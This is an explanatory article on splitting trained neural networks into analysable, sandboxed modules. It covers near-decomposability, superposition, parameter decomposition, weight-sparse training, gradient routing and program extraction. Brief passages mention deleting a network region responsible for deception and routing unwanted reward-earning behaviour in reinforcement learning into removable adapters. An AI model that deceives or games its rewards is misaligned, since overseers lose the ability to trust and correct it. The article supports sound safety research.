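# Decomposing learned code into sandboxed modules: when interacting components can and cannot be predicted in isolation

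## Learned programs, modules and sandboxes

Decomposition into sandboxed modules is a proposed way to make artificial intelligence safe. Engineers would split a trained neural network into parts small enough to analyse, confine each part so that it can affect the others only through known channels, and infer how the whole behaves from what they learn about the parts. The approach comes from ordinary engineering, where engineers check large machines part by part. Whether it works for neural networks depends largely on how the parts interact.

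### A program that nobody wrote

A neural network is a sequence of arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Its input, such as a picture or a piece of text, is represented as a list of numbers. A layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. Many layers then apply a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and a single position in such a layer is a neuron. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on a chosen objective, so no person decides what any given weight is for.

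A learned program is the computation that a network's trained weights carry out. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the weights to a compiled binary, the file of machine instructions that a computer executes and that people can hardly read. The architecture, meaning the fixed plan of layers, corresponds to the processor, and the activations correspond to the contents of memory while the program runs. Nobody could test an operating system on every possible input, but people do reverse-engineer very large binaries, because the code is a finite description of what happens on all of those inputs. The weights are also a finite description, which offers some hope of reverse-engineering them too. Olah also concludes that understanding a network should be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program.

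Written software begins as source code, which a compiler turns into a binary, whereas training a neural network goes straight from an objective to a set of weights, with nothing like source code in between, as the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* points out. Programmers use source code to divide a program into parts. A function, for example, has a declared interface that specifies the arguments it accepts and the value it returns. Someone who has checked a sorting function can then use it without thinking about how it works inside. Programmers often break these boundaries, but a reader can still check the code against the declaration.

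In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, the parts share a common workspace instead. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this workspace and calls it the residual stream. The model turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers, which starts that token's stream. Each layer in turn takes its input from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's, and the layers between them, called MLPs, work on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into scores for the next token. At every point, the stream is the sum of the original vector and everything the layers have added so far.

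In this design, a later layer can draw on any earlier one. If one layer writes to the stream through a matrix W₁ and a later one reads through a matrix W₂, the product W₂W₁ describes how much of the first layer's output the second picks up, however many layers lie between them. A layer's output stays in the stream until another layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) do this. Signals in the stream must also overlap, because it has too few dimensions to keep them all separate. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the stream carries the output of about a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

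Some components can still be separated. An attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, and two heads can write to disjoint subspaces of the residual stream and not interact. *Talking Heads*, a study of communication between layers, found narrow channels in trained language models. In these, earlier layers write a feature into a small subspace of the stream, and later layers read it from there. One channel in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has only three dimensions. Learned programs can therefore contain interfaces that nobody declared, but people have to find them before using them.

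### A heater and a cooler

A module is a part of a system with stated inputs and outputs that an engineer means to analyse separately. Its interface is the set of inputs and outputs through which it is supposed to affect everything else. A contract pairs an assumption about a module's inputs with a guarantee about its outputs.

Suppose a heater delivers 3 kilowatts, and its thermostat switches it on whenever the room is below 21 °C. The heater's contract is that it will bring the room to 21 °C and hold it there if the room loses heat at less than 3 kilowatts. A cooler removes 2 kilowatts, and its thermostat switches it on whenever the room is above 19 °C. The cooler's contract is that it will bring the room down to 19 °C and hold it there if the room gains heat at less than 2 kilowatts. Each device meets its contract when tested alone.

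Composition means joining modules into one system, in a chain, side by side or in a loop. In this example, it means putting both devices in the same room. Between 19 and 21 °C both run, and the heater adds 1 kilowatt more than the cooler removes, so the temperature climbs to 21 °C. The heater then switches on and off while the cooler runs continuously. If we ignore heat leaking through the walls, the heater is on two-thirds of the time, and the owner is constantly paying to put 2 kilowatts of heat into the room and take it out again. The cooler's guarantee has failed even though neither thermostat is faulty.

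An inspector could have predicted this from the two contracts, since one assumes less than 2 kilowatts of incoming heat and the other device can supply 3. But the inspector would have to count the air in the room as an interface, even though a wiring diagram shows no connection between the two devices. The air is like the residual stream in a transformer, because every component writes to it and reads from it.

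A sandbox limits what a module can read, write or call, whatever code runs inside it. In the room example, it might be a locked cabinet around the heater's controls, with one sensor wire going in and one switch wire coming out. The cabinet would stop a defective controller from tampering with the cooler's settings, but it wouldn't stop the heater and cooler from working against each other, because the heater's function is to warm the air.

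The problem is common enough that building codes address it. The Washington State Legislature's *WAC 51-11C-40341*, a section of the state's energy code, requires a thermostat that controls both heating and cooling to leave a band of at least 5 °F (2.8 °C) in which both supplies shut off or drop to a minimum. It adds a "setpoint overlap restriction" for zones that have two separate thermostats. National Research Council Canada says such rules are meant to limit the probability that controls will call for heating and cooling of one space at once. The rules constrain the relation between two settings, and inspecting only one of two thermostats cannot establish that relation. In the *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson makes the general point that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among components none of which has failed.

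### Four premises

A compositional argument infers a property of the whole system from properties that someone has shown for its modules separately. To work on a learned program, it needs four premises:

1. The system splits into parts.
2. Each part is simple enough to analyse.
3. The parts affect one another only through known interfaces.
4. A valid rule carries the properties of the parts to the whole.

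In the room, the first two hold easily, and the third holds only if we count the air. Even then, the fourth needs care, because we can't conclude that the pair keeps both contracts just because each device keeps its own. We must also check that each device's assumption stays true while the other is running. This check is central to contracts as a proof method.

Meeting one premise can also make another harder to meet. Cutting a system more finely makes each part easier to analyse, but it creates more interfaces and more for the combining rule to cover. In the extreme case Olah describes, if researchers could split a network's activations into features that each mean something, every weight would become a module, a connection between two features. The second premise would then be trivial to satisfy, but the fourth would have to cover hundreds of billions of parts in the largest models.

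Olah thinks modularity makes analysis easier, but that analysis is not possible without splitting activations into understandable pieces. He compares this to software, where one giant function is hard to follow, but memory that does not divide into meaningful variables would be far worse. This also bears on the third premise, since knowing where an interface lies is of limited use without knowing what the values crossing it represent.

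### Near-decomposability

The classic account of when a system can be studied in parts is Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Simon accepted that complex systems consist only of their parts, but argued that in practice, even for someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction, "it is not a trivial matter to infer the properties of the whole."

His own example, also about heat, was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At the start every cubicle has a different temperature. A few hours later the cubicles within any one room are nearly equal in temperature, while the rooms may still differ widely. After several days the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

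Simon writes rᵢⱼ for the rate at which heat flows from cubicle i to cubicle j per degree of difference between them. The rate is large for neighbours in the same room, small for neighbours on either side of a room wall, and zero for cubicles that do not touch. If the cubicles are listed room by room, the table of these rates has large entries only in square blocks along its diagonal, and no entry outside the blocks exceeds some small number ε. A system with such a table is nearly decomposable. For two cubicles on their own, the temperature difference shrinks as e^(−2rt), so it halves about every twenty minutes when r is 1 per hour and about every day and a half when r is 0.01 per hour.

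Two propositions follow, and Simon could draw on a proof from his work with Albert Ando the year before. In the short run, each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others, and in the long run its behaviour depends on them only in aggregate. Once the temperature has evened out within each room, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperatures in the whole building.

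Moving the cooler into the room next door illustrates both propositions. For the first few hours, each thermostat controls its own room almost independently. Over days, heat seeps from the warm room to the cool one, and both devices run a little more than they otherwise would. To calculate the heater's bill, the owner needs to know the average temperature next door, but not the temperature in each corner. Reducing the interaction to a single number is about the best that decomposition can offer when the parts are not fully independent.

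Simon wrote that such systems are vanishingly rare among all conceivable systems but common in nature. To explain why, he described two watchmakers who each build watches of 1,000 parts. One builds in stable subassemblies of ten parts, while the other builds without subassemblies, so his unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. If an interruption comes once in every hundred parts, Simon roughly estimated that the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. Complex things that arise step by step should therefore tend to consist of stable subassemblies. It is doubtful how far this applies to neural networks, because training ordinarily adjusts a complete network from the first step instead of assembling one from parts.

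Simon had to make an exception to near-decomposability for the economy, where consumption is strongly linked to most other subsystems, and the residual stream looks like a more severe case of the same exception. He also noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong, specific interactions over long distances, so nearness is a poor guide to which parts belong together. Heat flow is linear, and *Simon on complexity* (2013), a blog post on the essay, argues that non-linear interactions make it doubtful whether anyone can disentangle the influences of connected subsystems, since small initial differences can lead to large ones later. Neural networks are non-linear, so although they may still be nearly decomposable, weak links between their parts do not by themselves prove that the effects are weak.

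### Finding modules or building them in

Writers on AI safety forums took up the idea in two forms. One was to build the modules in deliberately, as in the early proposal *Intelligence modules*, which credits the idea to Eric Drexler. The other was to look for modules that training had produced by itself. For example, if a network had a region responsible for deception, researchers might delete it and retrain the rest.

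The forum post *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* argues for searching at the boundaries between a network's modules. For a customer who owns resources to trade with an artist who makes sculptures, their messages must pick out one sculpture or one bundle of resources and mean the same thing every time. If there are too many sculptures to number, the messages will describe them piece by piece in a regular format. According to the post, two specialised modules inside a network would have the same problem and would also develop a regular format. A researcher who decoded it could read everything that passes between the modules and alter it with few side effects. This argument assumes that the network contains such modules.

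One commenter, who had spent five years reading the MySQL database's source code, doubted it. He pointed to a function of more than 1,500 lines that refers to hundreds of variables and runs in almost every query. It was the result of twenty years of optimisation, and he expected training to produce similar code, using whichever existing variables happened to help. Another commenter replied that 1,500 lines are a small part of the codebase, that the function's own comments divide it into five phases, and that each of its tangled conditions involves perhaps four to eight of the hundreds of variables. The reply seems right about MySQL but is less reassuring about networks, because people chose those phases and wrote those comments.

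*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) applied a standard clustering method to trained models and got "highly enmeshed" clusters, a discouraging result for anyone hoping to find ready-made modules. Building modules in has worked better, at modest scale. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) gave language models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters a small extra module for each sensitive subject, such as virology, and steered what the models learned about that subject into it. Deleting a module left a model that performed much like one that had never seen the subject. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has not applied the method to its production models. Being able to switch off the knowledge in a module is still far short of understanding the module's whole behaviour.

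### Exact, bounded and probable

"Predicting the whole" can mean three things, and a decomposition may deliver one without the others.

The most demanding kind of prediction is exact, such as the temperature at noon tomorrow or the precise text that a model will produce. In chaotic systems, exact prediction can fail while weaker predictions still hold. Two runs of the Lorenz equations, a simplified model of convection, soon diverge if their starting points differ very slightly, but both always stay within the same limited region.

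Such a region bounds the behaviour. It is called an over-approximation, which is a set known to contain every possible output and usually some impossible ones. For the room with two thermostats, the range from 19 to 21 °C is a simple over-approximation. The temperature ends up in that range as long as each device can overcome the leakage through the walls, and the inspector can say so without knowing which device is stronger. A bound is enough for many safety questions, but a correct bound can still be too loose to use if it includes the outcomes that people most want to rule out.

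Estimating a probability requires less certainty. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a member of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the hope of calculating a learned program's chance of catastrophic failure from its structure, even if testing has not produced a single catastrophic sample. Such a calculation must account for how the parts' behaviour overlaps as well as how often each part does something. For example, a heater and a cooler that each run for half the day may run together for twelve hours or not at all.

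## Splitting a neural network into parts

A neural network is already divided into layers, neurons and attention heads. Treating these units as the modules often fails to satisfy the first premise, because one unit takes part in several unrelated computations or one computation runs through many units.

### Neurons, heads and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. An analyst who treated such a neuron as a module would have to describe all of its uses, and deleting it to remove one use would damage the others. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* that describing a network neuron by neuron would be perfectly accurate, but the description would be unnecessarily long and full of polysemantic parts.

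The usual explanation is superposition. A network in superposition represents more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons or dimensions, by letting the features overlap. Elhage and other researchers built a toy model of this in 2022. It squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to recover the original, computing

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b),

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Suppose there are three features, only two numbers to store them in, and b is zero. One solution gives each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120° between any two arrows. If only the first feature is present, the formula gives (1, −½, −½) before the ReLU and (1, 0, 0) after it, which is exactly right. If the first two features are present together, it gives (½, ½, −1) and then (½, ½, 0), so the model recovers each of them at half strength.

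This works well as long as the features rarely occur together. But it makes the features harder to study separately, because each of the two stored numbers carries information about at least two of them. Testing one feature at a time would also reveal no errors. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the hypothesis that ordinary, dense models approximate a much larger, untangled network with few connections. If that is right, a network may well have more real parts than neurons.

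Attention heads are often hard to treat as separate parts because a single computation uses several of them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed a small language model in which one head puts most of its attention on the token just before the current one. Other heads in the same layer also attend to recent tokens, and the weights responsible span several heads, though researchers would normally call the first one the previous-token head and attribute the behavior to it. Removing one thin slice of the layer's query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most of the other slices changed very little.

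Training can also concentrate a function in one part of a network. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) proves that in a toy model with three heads and three features, gradient descent (the ordinary training method) concentrates each feature in one head. The proof applies only when the random starting weights are sufficiently small, and it doesn't cover a model with far more features than heads, which is the situation superposition describes.

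Some verification methods split a network between layers, where the boundaries are clean. But a layer of a large model does many things, and a single computation can cross several layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that uses neurons scattered over several layers to store the fact that the sky is blue.

A network may also have parts that do not line up with its neurons. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) looks for such parts by training a transformation that divides a layer's activations into a portion for each of two tasks and a remainder. The transformation can be a grouping of the neurons, a rotation of the activation space, or any linear map. If a rotation separates two tasks that no grouping of neurons can separate, then neurons were the wrong units for splitting the network.

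### One module per class

Software engineers wanted to reuse and replace parts of a network, as programmers do with parts of a program. According to *What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026), a research group's summary of its own work, the group split a trained classifier into one module per class in 2020. The modules could be swapped and reused without retraining, and together they matched the original's accuracy. The group extended the method to convolutional networks, which process images, in 2022 and to recurrent networks, which process sequences, in 2023. It could then add a language to a translation model by adding a module.

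Matching accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, point out that a test set samples the possible inputs very thinly. The split version of a classifier can agree with the original on nearly every test image and still behave differently in close cases, where a small change to the input changes the answer. They therefore propose a contract that the decomposition must satisfy. The contract covers all inputs within a distance τ of the original's decision boundary, the set of points where its answer switches from one class to another. On those inputs, the recombined parts may disagree with the original at a rate of at most ε, any two parts must overlap by less than a threshold γ, and each part must be clearly smaller than the whole network.

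Both halves of this contract are necessary. Identical copies of the network would agree with it perfectly but split nothing, while small, distinct pieces chosen arbitrarily would not preserve what it does. Lee and colleagues searched for violations among inputs where the top scores nearly tie. Transformers trained on language tasks largely passed, but vision models often failed, which shows that a decomposition can look sound on a benchmark and still fail where the classifier is least certain. The definition covers classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels, so a good result for a language classifier may not carry over to a model that writes text.

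With one module per class, an analyst also knows which answer each module helps produce, but not how the module does so. To learn how, the analyst needs modules that correspond to steps in the network's computation.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition looks for those steps in the weights. It treats a network's weights as one long list of numbers and searches for other lists, called components, that add up to it. Ideally, each component does one job, and any given input needs only a few of them. In the example of the blue sky, one component would hold the relevant weights from every layer. Changing the weights along that component would alter the output only when the network uses the fact.

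Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components, in January 2025. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much the output depends on each component. It then runs the network on the sum of only the k components with the highest estimates, and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's. Other terms in the training objective make all the components add up to the original weights and keep each one simple. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, including a model of superposition and a network that computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons.

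The method was also impractical. Every component was as large as the whole network, so a decomposition into a thousand components needed a thousand times the memory. It required choosing in advance how many components to use on each input (k), although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses on a given input. It also relied on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what would happen if a component were missing.

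Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems in June of that year. They broke each weight matrix into much smaller pieces, and they tested whether the network needs a piece by removing it. They, too, used only toy models. The version of April 2026, by Bushnaq and colleagues at the company Goodfire, keeps this framework and applies it to a whole language model. It writes the weight matrix Wˡ of layer l as

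Wˡ ≈ Σ꜀ U꜀ˡ(V꜀ˡ)ᵀ,

where U꜀ˡ and V꜀ˡ are vectors and c numbers the pieces. Each term is a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind that does anything. It measures how strongly the incoming activations point along V, and adds that multiple of U to the output. A matrix of 768 by 3,072 weights has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece of it takes only 3,840 numbers to describe. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows the method to separate computations in superposition.

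Many sets of pieces would satisfy the formula, so the method makes four demands on them:

1. The pieces add up to the network's weights.
2. Any given input needs as few pieces as possible.
3. Any set of pieces that includes the needed ones is enough to reproduce the output.
4. Each piece is as simple as possible.

The first requirement is the easiest to meet, because whatever the pieces don't account for goes into a remainder, Wˡ − Σ꜀ U꜀ˡ(V꜀ˡ)ᵀ. Training keeps this remainder small and always treats it as unneeded.

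For the second, a separate neural network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every piece at every token. A piece with g = 1 must stay at full strength, while one with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output. Training pushes every g towards zero, limited only by the resulting loss of accuracy.

The rank-one form alone does not satisfy the fourth demand. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a theoretical network that fits 64 separate circuits into layers only 21 neurons wide. The circuits come in groups of eight, and the eight pieces in a group add up to a rank-one matrix, so the method could combine eight mechanisms into one piece. To discourage this, they added a penalty that grows slightly faster than linearly with how often a piece is needed. It favours several pieces with rare, specific uses over one piece with many uses.

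### Why an adversary removes the pieces

The third demand is the strictest, and it matters most for a compositional argument. Suppose piece A adds 1 to some score and piece B subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tests removing all the seemingly unneeded pieces together could label both as unneeded. But removing A alone would lower the score by 1, and removing B alone would raise it by 1, so both count as needed under the third demand.

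A worse way to cheat is to invent a separate piece for every training example, built to produce the right output on that example when all the other pieces are absent. This decomposition would reproduce the network perfectly on the training data, but it would be a lookup table with no relation to how the network works. The third demand excludes it, because irrelevant pieces must also be harmless when they are present.

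This lets an analyst combine explanations. If the pieces in a set S₁ explain the output on one input and those in S₂ explain it on another, the union of the two sets should still give the right output on both. The analyst could then begin with single examples and work towards larger areas of behaviour without starting again each time.

Checking every combination of removals is impossible with thousands of pieces, so the method samples them. It multiplies each piece by a number m between g and 1, runs the network on the altered weights Σ꜀ m꜀U꜀(V꜀)ᵀ, and compares the output with the original's. The stochastic version drew each m at random, which seldom produces a particular bad combination. If the damage appears only when ten specific unneeded pieces all fall below a tenth of their strength, random draws will cause it about once in ten billion attempts.

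The 2026 version keeps the random draws and adds an adversary, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers m to make the output worse. The adversary can weaken each piece only to the extent that the method has rated it unneeded. If the adversary can still make the output much worse, the rating was wrong, and training corrects either the pieces or their importances.

Demanding total robustness, though, would rule out decompositions that most people would accept as correct. In a network with superposition, circuits that are not in use still add a little noise, and a strong enough adversary can make enough of this noise add up to change the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, but they suggest asking which removals an analyst might realistically want to make.

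### A test on a small language model

The decomposed model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. The decomposition split only the 24 weight matrices outside those tables. It allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 were used. Processing a single token required an average of 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent.

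How well the pieces reproduce the model depends on how many are running. The loss in this table measures errors in predicting the next token. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in use | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unneeded pieces weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
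| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

By this measure, the small increase from 2.71 to 2.94 undoes almost nine-tenths of the training, because a language model's last improvements take the most training. The reduced model's text still resembles the original's in most cases. The needed pieces therefore capture much of what the model does but leave out its finer skills, which might include a rare dangerous behaviour.

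The adversarial test is harsher. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the gap between the original and altered predictions as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The gap was 0.83 after 20 steps of adjustment, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320 steps. Removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces therefore ruins the model, so the third demand is met only when the adversary is weak.

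The main rival method replaces MLP layers with transcoders, which are wide layers trained to give the same outputs while using only a few of their units on any input. A per-layer transcoder replaces one layer, while the units of a cross-layer transcoder can add to the output of several. Because a transcoder has a different design from the original, it can match the original's outputs through a different computation. Transcoders also tend to split features, replacing one broad unit with several narrow ones when they have more units.

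Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLP layers at once and found that their pieces lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same number of active parts, under all three ways of counting parts. But the two methods had been trained for different goals. When the goals matched, the clear advantage disappeared, although the pieces still performed better than transcoders when the test differed from the training goal. The difference was clearer on feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the standard amount, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the transcoders used nearly all of their available parts. A network with a fixed number of mechanisms should produce this stability.

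The researchers also edited the model by hand. They had found six pieces in one matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced one piece's output vector U with the direction that makes the letter "o" more likely, and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a weight matrix, to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 10 examples disturbed the nearby text less than the manual edit did, but disturbed the rest of the data more. One trained on 947 examples did better on both counts. Bushnaq and colleagues call their example cherry-picked, since they chose a task for which the model happened to have a few dedicated pieces, but editing a piece that their analysis had identified did have the effect they expected.

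Several limitations remain. The diagrams of interactions between pieces show how strongly one piece affected another, but not what function connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the diagram alone. There is no general measure of how simple a piece is. Some mechanisms consist of several pieces in different matrices, which a further step has to group together. That step considers only pieces active at the same token, so it can miss a mechanism that works across a sentence.

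An outside comparison was less favourable. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, tried the method on a single matrix of GPT-2 Small. The original form stopped improving before it was accurate enough for a fair comparison, so they used a variant with a different training goal instead. This suggests that the method is hard to tune on a model its inventors did not choose, but the result is not decisive, because the team was promoting its own method and had set up the competing one itself.

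The makers of today's leading closed models mostly keep their sizes secret, but GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 2,600 times as many as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed. If the number of pieces grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model the size of GPT-3 would have about 26 million pieces, but nobody knows whether it would grow that way. Larger models may also have mechanisms that a sum of small, separable pieces describes badly.

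### Training with few connections

All of these methods look for ways to divide a network that has already been trained. The alternative is to change the training so that the network forms separable parts from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this by forcing most of a transformer's weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each matrix and set the others to zero, until about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron could then connect to only a few positions in the residual stream, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many of them.

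To measure separation, they wrote 20 simple tasks in Python code, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of neurons and other units, that could still perform the task with everything else frozen at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

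The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe completely. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. Analyzing this circuit does not explain what the other 32 do.

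Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested, and Gao and colleagues used it to predict a failure. The circuit averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text, so a long enough list should dilute the signal and lead the model to close a nested list with too few brackets. The complete model failed in this way when they tested it, and so did dense models of similar ability. Decomposition aims for this kind of result, in which studying a part reveals something true about the whole, but this example covers only one behaviour in a small model trained only on code.

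Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues found it difficult to get past tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and they do not expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They also trained sparse models alongside dense ones, with learned translations between the two at each layer, so that changing a readable unit in the sparse model produces a matching change in the dense one. Early results were promising on one task and weaker on another.

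*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models have meanings on their own, far more than in dense models. If that holds up, it comes close to the extreme case Olah imagined, in which every weight is a module.

Yan and colleagues tried to get the benefits of sparsity without having to train a sparse model. They take a weight matrix W from an ordinary trained model and approximate it as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each position along the dimension shared by A and B becomes a unit that connects to only a few inputs and a few outputs. They applied this to one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, and the units formed smaller circuits than those of the methods they compared it with.

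Replacing one matrix leaves the rest of the network unchanged, but when Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices in the layers of GPT-2 Small, the small errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. Retraining the non-zero entries reduced it to 3.44, about the same as a model trained to be sparse from the start (3.45), with less than 1 per cent of the training text. Both models kept roughly a third of their weights, so they were much less sparse than a model that keeps one in a thousand. Yan and colleagues also warn that their units interact and should not all be treated as independent.

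### Separating by subject

Sparse training produces small parts but does not determine what each one does. Other methods start with larger blocks and are designed to give each one a specific function.

The simplest method is to add a term to the training objective that rewards modularity. Golechha and colleagues, who found enmeshed clusters in ordinary models, also trained networks with a penalty on connections between clusters. The circuits for individual tasks became smaller, but the clusters did not specialise more by task, so reducing the connections between clusters evidently doesn't determine what each one learns.

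Mixture-of-experts models look modular because some of their layers contain many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small learned router sends each token to a few of them. But training rewards the router for good predictions, and an expert that handles fragments of ten subjects can serve that goal as well as one that handles a single subject. Gao and colleagues also note that nearly all the weights in such a model are non-zero, so each expert is dense and could contain tangled circuits. They suggest making the experts themselves sparse, but leave this to future work. Designers who want experts to specialise can assign them by subject, as the earlier DEMix design did with domains of text.

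Gradient routing goes further by controlling which data can update which weights. A gradient specifies how to adjust each weight during training. The developer labels some of the training data and blocks its gradients from most of the network, so that what the model learns from that data collects in a region added for the purpose. Developers can later delete the region if they want to remove the capability. The original version made training inefficient. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) found that its final loss was roughly what a model trained on loosely filtered data had reached after 20 per cent of training, and proposed a variant with a better balance between removing the targeted capability and keeping the others.

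Roland and colleagues' modules for sensitive subjects, such as virology, belong to this family. Each MLP in their model has a large core and several small additions, and its output is the sum

h_out = Σᵢ mᵢEᵢ(h_in),

where Eᵢ is a module and mᵢ is 1 if it is switched on and 0 if not. The core always runs. When a batch of virology text comes up in training, the virology module always learns from it, but the rest of the network does so only some of the time, in 30 to 50 per cent of such batches in their main experiments. Raising that share makes the model better at virology and the separation worse. On general text they sometimes switch on a module at random, so that the core learns to work with or without it.

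The separation score was how far through its training the ordinary model was when it reached the same loss. In a test on children's stories, a 26-million-parameter model scored 0.95 on the subjects it kept, against 0.96 for separate models trained on filtered data. Its general ability was only slightly lower, at 0.94 against 0.96, and one training run replaced five separate runs. General ability was about 0.88 when the number of removable subjects varied between 4 and 20.

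Deleting a module removes only what the rest of the network could not supply. After Roland and colleagues switched off the module for stories about deadlines, the model scored 0.61 on those stories, meaning that it still predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 61 per cent of the way through training. A score of zero would mean that nothing was left. The filtered model, which had never seen a story from that category, scored 0.65. Most of what it takes to write about a deadline is ordinary English, which is stored in the core. Removal also withstood retraining on about half a million tokens of the forbidden subject roughly as well as filtering did, though Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could recover part of the capability from either kind of model.

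Developers have since used the method to isolate behaviours rather than subjects. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards and can pick up unwanted ways of earning them. Training directs the unwanted behaviour into a removable adapter. The first such experiment, in 2024, used a model of 273,000 parameters moving around a grid of 25 squares. The 2026 paper used models of 8 billion parameters for reinforcement learning and 32 billion for ordinary fine-tuning, the largest so far by its own account. These models are hundreds of times larger than the one that Bushnaq and colleagues took apart. Gradient routing has been applied to larger models because it has a more modest aim, which is only to put a behaviour where developers can delete it.

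## Analysing one part alone and checking it with the others present

Splitting a network helps only if someone can then work out what the parts do. A part may be simple enough for a person to read, as Gao and colleagues read their 12-node circuit for closing strings. It may be simple enough for a computer to rewrite as a few lines of code, or some bound on its behaviour may have a short proof. A part can be simple in one of these ways but not in the others. Even after reading a circuit, a person can misdescribe it. A computer can prove how accurate a network is by running it on every possible input, without anyone understanding how the network works.

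### Rewriting a network as code

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built a system called MIPS that turns a small trained network into a Python program without human help. It works on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Their only memory is a hidden state h, a short list of numbers that they update at every step:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) and yᵢ = g(hᵢ),

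where x is the input and y the output. MIPS proceeds in four steps:

1. It searches for the smallest network that learns the task perfectly.
2. It tidies the weights. Many sets of weights compute the same function, and training settles on an arbitrary one, so MIPS converts the network to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It records the hidden states. If they fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid, MIPS labels each one with bits or whole numbers, and f and g become lookup tables.
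4. It searches for a short formula that reproduces each table, and puts the formulas into a Python template.

After a network learned to add binary numbers, its 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four clusters, which encoded two bits, the output digit and the carry. The extracted program takes the two input digits and the old carry. It outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and sets the new carry to 1 if at least two of them are. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that this program adds any two binary numbers correctly. The proof covers only the program. The network might stop matching it on much longer numbers, because its hidden state could drift out of the clusters.

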